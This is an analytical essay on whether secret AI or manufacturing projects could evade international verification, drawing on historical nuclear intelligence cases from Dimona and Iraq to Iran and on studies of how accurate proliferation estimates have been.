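In a November 2025 blog post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, argued that a country would find it hard to sign and then cheat. A covert project needs chips and researchers, and both are scarce. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow almost every new one from the factory. The most important researchers may number only in the hundreds, and the post's author guessed that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 stopped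 work. On this view, governments that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused them.

Even with all this in place, the author guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, some hidden by their owners before the agreement and some made up of pooled gaming chips. The low end is more than 600 times the amount the agreement would let anyone keep together unmonitored. But the guess covers the whole world, and chips scattered among many owners do not by themselves amount to a covert project. The team also expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

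A determined state could gather a good part of such a hoard in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power the site without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing them.

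Optimists can reply that a hidden project also has to be fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the owner of the few chips left hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario as giving a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough, which would make it not worth attempting. The reader disagreed, arguing that China might sign and cheat simply to slow America down, and would then gain even if its project failed. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group describes its model of covert projects as a best guess and says that many team members had different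 intuitions about it.

Covert research is harder to find than hidden chips. Scher lists eight ways to find or deter it, including paying whistleblowers, offering their families asylum, interviewing researchers and running sting operations. He concedes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint. Researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes many more chips, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

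Scher also expects AI systems to be doing much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Watching a few hundred specialists would then achieve much less, and optimists about detection trust evidence from people most.

The institute's argument depends on a scarce component that a handful of companies make and that inspectors could track from the production line. The argument is hard to apply to a secret factory that runs on ordinary goods, because it would have no such component. No treaty gives inspectors a general right to look for such a factory, so finding it would require ordinary intelligence work.

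## The view that the signs would be seen but misread

Ordinary intelligence work usually turns up something, such as an attaché's photograph of a building site or a businessman's account of what an acquaintance told him. People who hold the third view accept that agencies would collect such evidence about a hidden programme, but doubt that anyone would understand it in time. Analysts interpret new facts using the explanations they already have. If they expect a country to build centrifuges, they look for centrifuges, and may mistake a plant that works by another method for heavy industry. A mediocre cover story can therefore survive for years if analysts find it more familiar than the truth.

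### Dimona, 1958 to 1967

Israel signed a secret agreement with France in October 1957 for a reactor that could produce plutonium, and builders started work near the desert town of Dimona early in 1958. American intelligence did not recognise the site as a reactor site until late 1960. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) collects declassified American papers showing that officials received a series of clues and failed to follow them up.

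In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, Ernst David Bergmann, told an American diplomat that Israel planned to build an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that an American company was already building openly at Soreq. The State Department filed the diplomat's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy, which made it harder to find for anyone tracing Israel's nuclear work. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* adds that secret sources reported on the desert site in mid-1959, but analysts discounted the report because it also contained plainly untrue information. In June 1959, Norwegian officials told an American atomic energy official that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, which some reactors need in order to run on natural uranium. A memorandum about this reached the middle levels of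 the State Department but went no higher until December 1960.

The first explicit mention of the reactor that Cohen and Burr found dates from the summer of 1960. An employee of the company that had built the Soreq reactor told American diplomats he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. In October the State Department sent its embassies a list of technical questions from the CIA, marked as routine. An American representative in Paris asked a French atomic energy official, who flatly denied that France was helping to build a power reactor. This was strictly true, since the Dimona reactor was not meant to generate power.

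The Israelis had no single cover story. In September 1960 the American ambassador was flying over the desert in a helicopter when someone on board asked about a large construction site. Addy Cohen, the treasury official guiding the party, said it was a textile plant. He told the two historians in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot, and that it was not wholly false, because there was a textile plant near Dimona. Other officials described the site as a metallurgical research centre, a weather station or part of a new university. One told an American aid director that it was a military installation and that he should ask his military attaché. By the end of the year attachés had photographed the site, and the reactor's dome was plainly visible.

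Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, finally connected the clues when he went to Israel that autumn to advise on training. He noticed that the Israelis were preparing far more nuclear specialists than their declared projects needed, and one of his hosts let slip that a laboratory expected to handle gram quantities of plutonium. On 8 December 1960, a week after officials in Washington had debriefed him, the intelligence agencies jointly concluded that producing plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the site. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed the delay on poor communication and analysis, not on a lack of evidence. The committee thought the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier.

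Some people involved suspected that the failure was partly deliberate. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photographic analyst, recalled that in 1958 his centre had used spy-plane pictures to identify the excavations as a probable nuclear site. He said that President Eisenhower saw the pictures and did not react. A later CIA station chief in Tel Aviv believed that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held information back. Cohen and Burr report these claims without endorsing them. If they are true, Dimona is a weaker example of misreading, because some officials understood the signs and chose not to act.

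The American government took about three years to detect the reactor. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in 1967, between nine and ten years after the agreement with France, so the American government still had more than six years to respond, but for most of that time it misunderstood what it had found.

### What the visitors to Dimona missed

To get a bomb from a reactor, someone has to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and Israel was building a six-storey underground plant at Dimona to do it. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a newly declassified American report from December 1960 that correctly said the project would include such a plant. Until the late 1960s, every later American estimate that Burr and Cohen know of treated the plant's existence as an open question. They cannot explain how the finding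 was lost, though perhaps very few people ever saw it.

American scientists visited Dimona eight or nine times between 1961 and 1969 (published counts differ) and never found the plant. The Israelis told them Dimona was a civilian research centre where the country was preparing for nuclear power. Kessler (2025), in *How Israel deceived the United States about its nuclear weapons program*, reports that builders put false walls around the lifts that led underground. He also cites the journalist Seymour Hersh, who wrote that technicians rehearsed in a fake control room whose instruments seemed to show the reactor running at its declared power.

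The terms of the visits made the deception easier. Before the 1965 visit, Washington asked for at least two days on site, access to operating records and the right to take independent measurements. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans come as guests, not inspectors. They had about ten hours and did not see inside every building. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports that the team still considered this a satisfactory basis for a judgement and found "no near-term possibility of a weapons development program". Their hosts had described a centre short of money and direction, and although the slowdown was real, it also supported the cover story.

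A mistaken assumption misled the Americans as much as the false walls did. Their analysts believed that Israel would need a new political decision to build a separation plant, and that they would probably detect it. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020) notes that the plant had been in the design from the beginning, so there was no new decision to detect. Some officials doubted the civilian story. Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina and ordered a nuclear-capable missile from a French company. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was convinced that the Israelis wanted weapons. But neither he nor the other doubters knew about the underground plant.

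A direct warning did not change the official view either. In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Dimona had a separation plant or was about to complete one, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's intelligence bureau found parts of this plausible and wanted the next visiting team to look into it. The team went in April. It is not known whether its members had seen the warning. In their preliminary report, quoted in Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, they stated categorically that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices.

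Like the Americans, other intelligence services had trouble establishing what weapons Israel had. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* found that West German intelligence was still looking in 1985 for proof that Israel had operational weapons, and that East German spies relied largely on what Western officials believed.

### Iraq's obsolete machines

In Iraq, foreign analysts failed to consider the right technology, whereas at Dimona the technology was familiar and the Israelis hid its purpose. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium and tried several methods. Most outside experts expected it to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq worked on centrifuges but relied mainly on the calutron, a machine that sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which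 bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and abandoned them once it had a cheaper method.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes two beliefs that protected Iraq's calutron programme. American and Soviet experts thought nobody would choose such outdated technology for a bomb. Intelligence agencies expected to detect any such attempt early, because calutrons need so much space and electricity. Analysts therefore had little reason to look for calutrons, and could easily take the absence of reports as proof that there were none.

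Davis and Kay, who had served as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, called the oversight a major intelligence error in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, one shared by national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. They noted that the materials and electronics for calutrons were uncontrolled goods that any research laboratory could buy, although the quantities might have raised questions. They estimated that the whole weapons programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, several times the sum that Hymans gives. Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, but they saw only the declared facilities, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

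The largest calutron plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was always visible from the air. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American pilot who had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its biggest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. The Americans concluded that the plant must be important and bombed it heavily, still without knowing what it was.

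The ceasefire terms gave inspectors a right of access that few states would grant voluntarily. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found stripped buildings, burned records and rubble spread to hide traces of earlier work. Iraq said that the Tarmiya site had made transformers. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the site's huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit this explanation. The inspectors could see that Iraq's explanation was wrong but did not yet know what the site had been used for.

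The answer came from people who recognised the equipment. An Iraqi defector told foreign officials that he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Satellite and aerial pictures showed Iraqis digging up and moving large metal discs, which the experts now understood were magnets.

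A second team searched for the magnets in June. Guards at one military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, by which time the camp was empty. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. While officials argued at the gate, inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred lorries leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove round to intercept the convoy and, although Iraqi security men fired at them, photographed the magnets. Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July.

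Tarmiya had eight separators running in a hall designed for 70. At full capacity, the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, though Davis and Kay did not know whether the Iraqis would have managed this. Its total declared output was about 600 grams of uranium, enriched on average to only 4 percent. Thorne objected to calling calutrons "obsolete", because computers and modern accelerator technology could greatly improve them for a government that did not care much about cost. Davis and Kay thought that experts had misjudged the method partly because they ignored what modern controls could add to it.

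Opinion then moved quickly in the other direction. In July a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) suggested Iraq might already have made "massive amounts" of enriched uranium. Davis and Kay suspected that Iraq had a centrifuge plant inspectors had not yet found, and thought it would probably restart its programme if left alone.

### The aluminium tubes

Analysts who had missed a programme in 1991 were determined not to miss the next one. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and officials in Jordan seized a shipment. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, but centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to enrichment and closely matched the casing of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Army specialists, whose field was conventional weapons, wrongly advised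 that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement, stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The Energy Department's analysts rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted that conclusion on other grounds. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence supported neither. The other evidence included purchases of magnets and machine tools, which also had civilian uses, and reports, some based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball supplied the main account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and later admitted he had invented it.

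The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The tubes were for rockets. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and therefore treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive. It also criticised them for "layering", which meant building new judgements on earlier ones and leaving out the earlier doubts.

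Analysts had learned from the calutrons that a weapons programme might use poor technology, but the lesson was hard to apply. In a declassified paper written after the Gulf War, the CIA correctly noted that Iraq had used "inefficient and outdated enrichment technologies" before. But an analyst who takes this too far can no longer count a poor technical fit as evidence against a weapons programme, and then almost any purchase of metal looks suspicious.

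Saddam Hussein's behaviour made the error easier to make. He had obstructed inspectors for years, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. American analysts took his evasiveness as a sign that he had something to hide.

### The factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. American officials said the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, secretly collected near the plant, in which a laboratory had reportedly found a chemical used to make VX.

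Journalists who visited the ruins found a medicine factory. American officials had first said they knew of no commercial products from the plant, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicines and had a UN-approved contract to send veterinary drugs to Iraq. The officials also had not known that Salah Idris, a Saudi-based businessman, had bought it a few months earlier. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers found no trace of the suspect chemical in new samples from the site. Other critics argued that a single sample was too little to rely on, and that the laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide residue for the chemical.

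None of this proves that the plant was innocent. A factory can make medicines in one room and something else in another, and samples taken after an explosion cannot show what was in the soil months earlier. President Clinton and several of his senior officials told the 9/11 Commission that they still believed they had been right. But the commission noted in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Sudan asked for a UN investigation soon after the strike, and the United States opposed it.

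The commission's report also explains why officials acted on so little evidence. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, had asked what they would say if they spared the plant and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. A government that fears such a loss may reasonably attack on evidence that leaves a large chance of error, but it will then hit more innocent factories.

### Why ordinary goods mislead in both directions

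Dual-use goods can lead analysts to miss a real programme or to imagine one. The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds: the chance that a plant hides a weapons programme divided by the chance that it doesn't. A new clue changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the clue if the plant is guilty ÷ chance of the clue if it is innocent).

Suppose a weapons plant is three times as likely as an innocent one to buy precision machine tools, and a plant buys some. An analyst who thought there was a 2 percent chance that it was a weapons plant now puts the chance at about 6 percent and moves on to other work. A colleague who began at 80 percent ends at about 92 percent and writes a warning. Both have reasoned correctly, but the purchase is too weak a clue to bring their estimates close together, so each conclusion depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.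 If the clue had been a thousand times as likely at a weapons plant, they would have ended at about 95 percent and more than 99 percent.

Three clues like the machine-tool one would raise the sceptical analyst's estimate from 2 percent to about 36 percent, provided that each is independent evidence. If analysts suspect the magnets because of the tubes, and the tubes because of the magnets, they are counting one assumption twice.

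An agency that lowered its standard of proof and raised the alarm at a 5 percent probability would be more likely to catch another site like Tarmiya, but it would also falsely accuse many more rocket workshops and medicine factories. Reducing both errors at once requires evidence that better distinguishes illicit plants from legitimate ones.

### The particles of 1949

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the best example of evidence prevailing over analysts' expectations. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and possibly as early as mid-1950, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviet Union secretly exploded one on 29 August 1949. Within days, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive particles on a paper filter.

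The discovery was less automatic than popular accounts make it seem, as an article in Cabinet (2009) points out. The detection system had already raised more than a hundred alarms, all with natural causes. On 9 September the director of the CIA could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a memorandum that Foreign Policy has reproduced. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996) describe how the Naval Research Laboratory had hurriedly built equipment to collect and measure radioactive debris. Chemists then identified products of nuclear fission in the samples and worked out roughly when the explosion had happened. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, still preferred to believe that a Soviet reactor had blown up. On 23 September Truman announced that there had been an "atomic explosion" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First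 Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949).

The chemists knew what fission debris looked like because the United States had set off eight atomic bombs and collected samples from several of them. Hardly anything else could have produced the same mixture, so the evidence was strong enough to convince people who had expected no Soviet bomb for another four years. However, the debris appeared only after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, too late to warn of a programme whose pace analysts had misjudged throughout.

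A chemist who found residue from atomically precise manufacturing would have no reference sample, and would probably attribute it to a semiconductor plant or a university laboratory. The first unmistakable evidence might be a finished product, which would come as late as the Soviet test did.

Analysts could instead check whether a plant's power supply, staff and purchases suit the product it claims to make. They can do this without knowing what it really makes. Tarmiya used far too much electricity for a transformer factory. Gomberg became suspicious because Israel was training too many specialists for its declared projects. The same test would have helped prevent the error over the tubes, because they suited Iraq's rockets very well.

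This method has two weaknesses. It can show that an explanation is false without revealing the true one, as happened to the first inspectors at Tarmiya. Many honest companies also have odd electricity bills. The method also works poorly against a real business with a small secret laboratory inside, because almost everything about the business will match its cover. A government would then probably need an insider to explain what the laboratory was for, as the defector did in Iraq.

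### Whether agencies learn, and what access can correct

Agencies do learn from their mistakes. The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to look beyond declared material and gave governments a reason to accept the additional protocol. Since 2007, written standards have required American intelligence analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider other explanations. Centrifuge specialists correctly identified the tubes in 2002, so part of the remedy is to listen to people with the right expertise. But agencies learn most readily from the last surprise. In 1991 they learned that a hostile state might be hiding more than anyone suspected, and that lesson helped lead them to overestimate what Iraq was hiding in 2002.

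Inspectors can correct a misreading if they have enough freedom to investigate. At Dimona they had a few hours, a guided tour and no right to take measurements, and each visit strengthened the false belief. In Iraq in 1991 they could arrive without notice, use leads from foreign intelligence and return to a site when new evidence appeared. Even so, Iraqi officials kept blocking them, and the inspectors needed the UN Security Council's support to continue.

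Inspectors also exposed the error over the tubes before the war. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, examined the rocket programme and traced the history of the purchases. A little over three months later, on 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his agency had found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. He also reported that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. The American government did not accept these findings, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

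## How secret nuclear programmes were discovered, and how good the estimates were

Two weeks before ElBaradei told the Security Council that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, he was in Iran to see a programme that his agency, the IAEA, had missed. Officials at Natanz, south of Tehran, showed him a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges and underground halls with room for some 50,000. Iran had begun its centrifuge work eighteen years earlier, in 1985. Because the IAEA was right about Iraq but late in Iran, conclusions about how well governments detect secret programmes depend heavily on which case is chosen.

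### How the sites came to light

Natanz became public in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, described it at a press conference in Washington as a factory for reactor fuel. In December a private American institute studied commercial satellite images and concluded that the site was probably a centrifuge plant. Western intelligence agencies seem to have been watching the construction before the press conference, but they have not published what they knew or how they knew it.

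Iranian engineers had tested earlier centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which passed for a watch factory. When inspectors asked to take samples there in early 2003, Iran refused. It allowed sampling in August, after workmen had rebuilt much of the interior, but the IAEA's laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted the tests in October. From above, Kalaye looked like Tehran's many other workshops, and inspectors took an interest in it only after they had begun investigating Iran.

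Western agencies did better with Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders said they already knew about it, and American officials said they had followed the site for several years. The officials believed Iran had written only because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. It did not start enriching uranium until more than two years after the announcement.

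Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001, with North Korean help. American officials said in April 2008 that they had seen hints of nuclear cooperation between the two countries for years, and that satellite pictures had shown a large building whose purpose analysts could not determine. The Syrians had hidden the reactor's distinctive shape behind false walls and a flat roof, and had buried the pipes to the Euphrates. In the spring of 2007 Israel shared photographs taken inside the building, which showed a near copy of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The CIA was then confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for separating plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb the reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September, when it was close to starting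 up.

North Korea revealed its enrichment plant itself. In November 2010, officials at Yongbyon showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, far more than he had expected. The hall was in an old fuel-making building at the country's best-known nuclear site. Satellites had photographed the building's new blue roof, but not what was under it. American officials had accused North Korea of secret enrichment in 2002, largely because of its purchases abroad. The North Koreans told Hecker they had started building the plant in April 2009. Specialists doubted that anyone could build it so quickly without practice, and suspected there was an earlier plant somewhere else.

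South Africa announced in 1970 that it had a new method of enriching uranium, so it had to hide only what the uranium was for. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which confirmed the find with its own satellites, and South Africa abandoned the test under diplomatic pressure. It kept working on the bomb and had its first device about two years later. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, after his government had dismantled all six weapons.

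| Programme | Start | Recognition | Detection lag | First source of discovery | Was there still time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona | 1957 | 1960 | 3 years | Scattered reports and photographs, which a visiting engineer helped connect | Yes, more than six years |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 | 3 years | Soviet satellite pictures | Yes, about two years, but pressure stopped only the test |
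| Iraq, calutrons | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector and post-war inspectors | Yes, because Iraq had lost a war |
| Libya | 1995 | 2000 | 5 years | Intelligence on its supplier | Yes, Libya gave up in 2003 |
| Iran, Natanz | 1985 for centrifuge work, about 2000 for the site | 2002 | 17 years or 2 | Undisclosed intelligence and an exile group | Yes |
| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | By 2009 | 3 years or less | Undisclosed intelligence | Yes, more than two years before it enriched |
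| Syria, Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside | Yes, a few months |
| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 for the effort, 2010 for the plant | About 5 years, or more than 10 | Purchases abroad, then North Korea's invitation | Not by 2010, as it had tested bombs in 2006 and 2009 |

The starting dates are approximate, and choosing a different one can greatly change the measured lag. Iran's lag is two years counted from the start of construction at Natanz, but seventeen counted from the first work on centrifuges, although Western governments were already suspicious of Iran's purchases during the 1990s. For a new technology, the longer measure is probably better, because governments would have the most time to respond if they discovered the programme during the research.

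In seven of the eight rows, a foreign government recognised the programme before the state had a bomb. That is a better record than the long lags suggest, but Israel and South Africa built their weapons anyway. At Al Kibar, the deadline for an attack came well before any bomb could be built, because attacking the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material.

Satellites photographed several of these sites before anyone could identify them. The explanation usually came from people, or from something taken from inside the site. The National Research Council's committee would have expected roughly this.

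Routine inspections produced none of the first discoveries in the table. Their one comparable success was in North Korea in 1992, when the IAEA analysed samples from Yongbyon and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In his 2023 review of nuclear verification, Mauricio Baker judged the record fairly encouraging for future treaties despite the weakness of routine inspections, but he could count only programmes that were eventually discovered.

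### Iran since the 2025 strikes

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that foreign governments had spent years finding and watching. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

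The IAEA has still not seen the Iranian enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members on 13 November that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts remained unknown.

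The agency has also lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates this estimate to 13 June 2025 and reports that in September 2026 the IAEA could not establish how much uranium there was, what form it was in, or where it was. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access in late November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

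The public has therefore learned little about the plant or the uranium in seventeen months, though intelligence agencies may know much more than the IAEA can say. The case also suggests that detecting a programme is not enough to control it, since Iran had declared the plant and inspectors had measured the uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram. A stock of material is easier to hide than a production programme, and this uranium has already undergone nearly all the enrichment that a bomb requires. A small plant could finish the work quickly, leaving other governments little time to respond.

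### Scoring the estimates

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often intelligence agencies are right, because failures attract more investigations and books than correct estimates do. Several scholars have therefore scored large numbers of estimates for accuracy.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) checked seven National Intelligence Estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons that American agencies wrote between 1957 and 1966. He extracted each statement about whether a country wanted nuclear weapons or would come to want them, and converted words such as "probably" into odds. He counted a statement as correct if it gave odds above 50 percent to something that happened, or below 50 percent to something that did not. He discarded 54 of the 253 statements because they used terms such as "might", which no outcome could prove wrong. Nearly 80 percent of the remaining 199 were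 correct.

Accuracy improved suddenly between 1957 and 1960, which the average does not show. Miller's online appendix puts it at 39 percent for 1957, 56 percent for 1958, 92 percent for 1960 and above 80 percent for the next two estimates. When analysts expressed certainty, they were right 6 times out of 14 in 1957 and 1958, and 29 times out of 31 in the 1960s.

Miller's figures also allow a stricter test, comparing the analysts with someone who answered "no" to every question. In 1957 and 1958, that person would have been right 58 percent of the time, while the analysts were right 49 percent of the time. In the 1960s, always answering "no" would have been right 64 percent of the time and the analysts were right 87 percent of the time, so by then they clearly had some knowledge of the programmes. But they still wrongly answered "no" in 13 of the 56 assessments where the answer turned out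 to be "yes".

Miller attributes the improvement in the estimates to learning from early failures, and the appendix tests several other explanations. President Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but he took office in 1961, after the improvement. The Corona spy satellites arrived in 1959, about when the estimates improved, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the largest improvements were for European allies and Japan. The estimates improved most for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that paying attention to a suspect country makes estimates of it more accurate. However, the estimates of Israel, the country on the list with a large hidden plant, became less accurate after 1958.

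Schneider (2020), in *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, covers many of the same documents but judges them less favourably. He took 12 declassified American assessments of the worldwide spread of nuclear weapons, written between 1957 and 1991, and compared the number of states each predicted would pursue or acquire the bomb with the number that did. Eight assessments predicted far too many and three slightly too few. The remaining one got the total right because its errors cancelled out, so none of the 12 was right about every country.

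Schneider argues that analysts usually knew what a country could build but had little idea what its leaders wanted, so they assumed that a country able to build a bomb would probably do so. Of the 40 to 50 states with the industry and expertise to try, about 35 took some steps towards nuclear weapons, and only ten acquired them. An internal American review in 1985 criticised the estimates for giving proliferation "an air of technological inevitability". Schneider also argues that the estimates were better in the 1960s because most of the countries in question were Western allies, where American diplomats could ask around. They worsened again in the 1970s as attention moved to countries that Americans knew less well.

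A gloomy forecast can also seem alarmist in retrospect if it led Washington to put pressure on a government, which then dropped its plans. Schneider says his results stay the same when he allows for this.

Other surveys have found the same bias. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, concluded that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had been too pessimistic, and that independent experts made this error more than intelligence agencies did. Schneider cites a 2014 study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, which found that estimates for individual countries were usually too high as well. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early conference version of that study, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a weapons programme, and attributed the errors mainly to the influence of policy. In *Weapons grade*, Koch describes Montgomery's results in 2010 as showing that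 the United States had overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery thought that estimates tended to become more alarming as relations with a country got worse.

One of those nine judgements soon looked less secure. In 2010 Montgomery considered the American claims about North Korean enrichment dubious, but in November of that year Hecker saw the centrifuges himself. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated how fast the work was going. But scholars can score an estimate only against what is known when they score it, and in this case the evidence was incomplete.

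The tendency to raise false alarms extends beyond nuclear analysts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, spent several years in archives comparing how American, British, West German and East German intelligence services had followed foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he put American and British accuracy at well over 90 percent, while the continental European services were wrong about half the time. Most errors were underestimates, which since the 1960s had been ten times as common as overestimates. The 2002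 overestimate of Iraq's programme was a major exception.

Bollfrass also found that agencies judged large and complex programmes less accurately than small ones. Size probably does help an agency notice that a programme exists, as optimists about detection expect, but a large programme also gives analysts more to misunderstand, particularly if it includes a real nuclear power industry. National estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even where the inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared plants.

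### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions. Schneider and Yusuf looked mainly at forecasts of how many countries would have the bomb in ten years' time. Bollfrass also included judgements about what a country was currently doing and could already make, which are easier to get right. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass's closer study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that the intelligence services usually described current capabilities accurately. When analysts admitted they did not know something, it concerned intentions far more often than capabilities.

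The direction of the errors fits this difference too. An analyst can overestimate how many countries want a bomb and underestimate the progress of the few that are determined to build one. American intelligence underestimated both Pakistan and North Korea, even though they were fairly open about their ambitions. Underestimation is the more relevant error for someone worried about a hidden factory.

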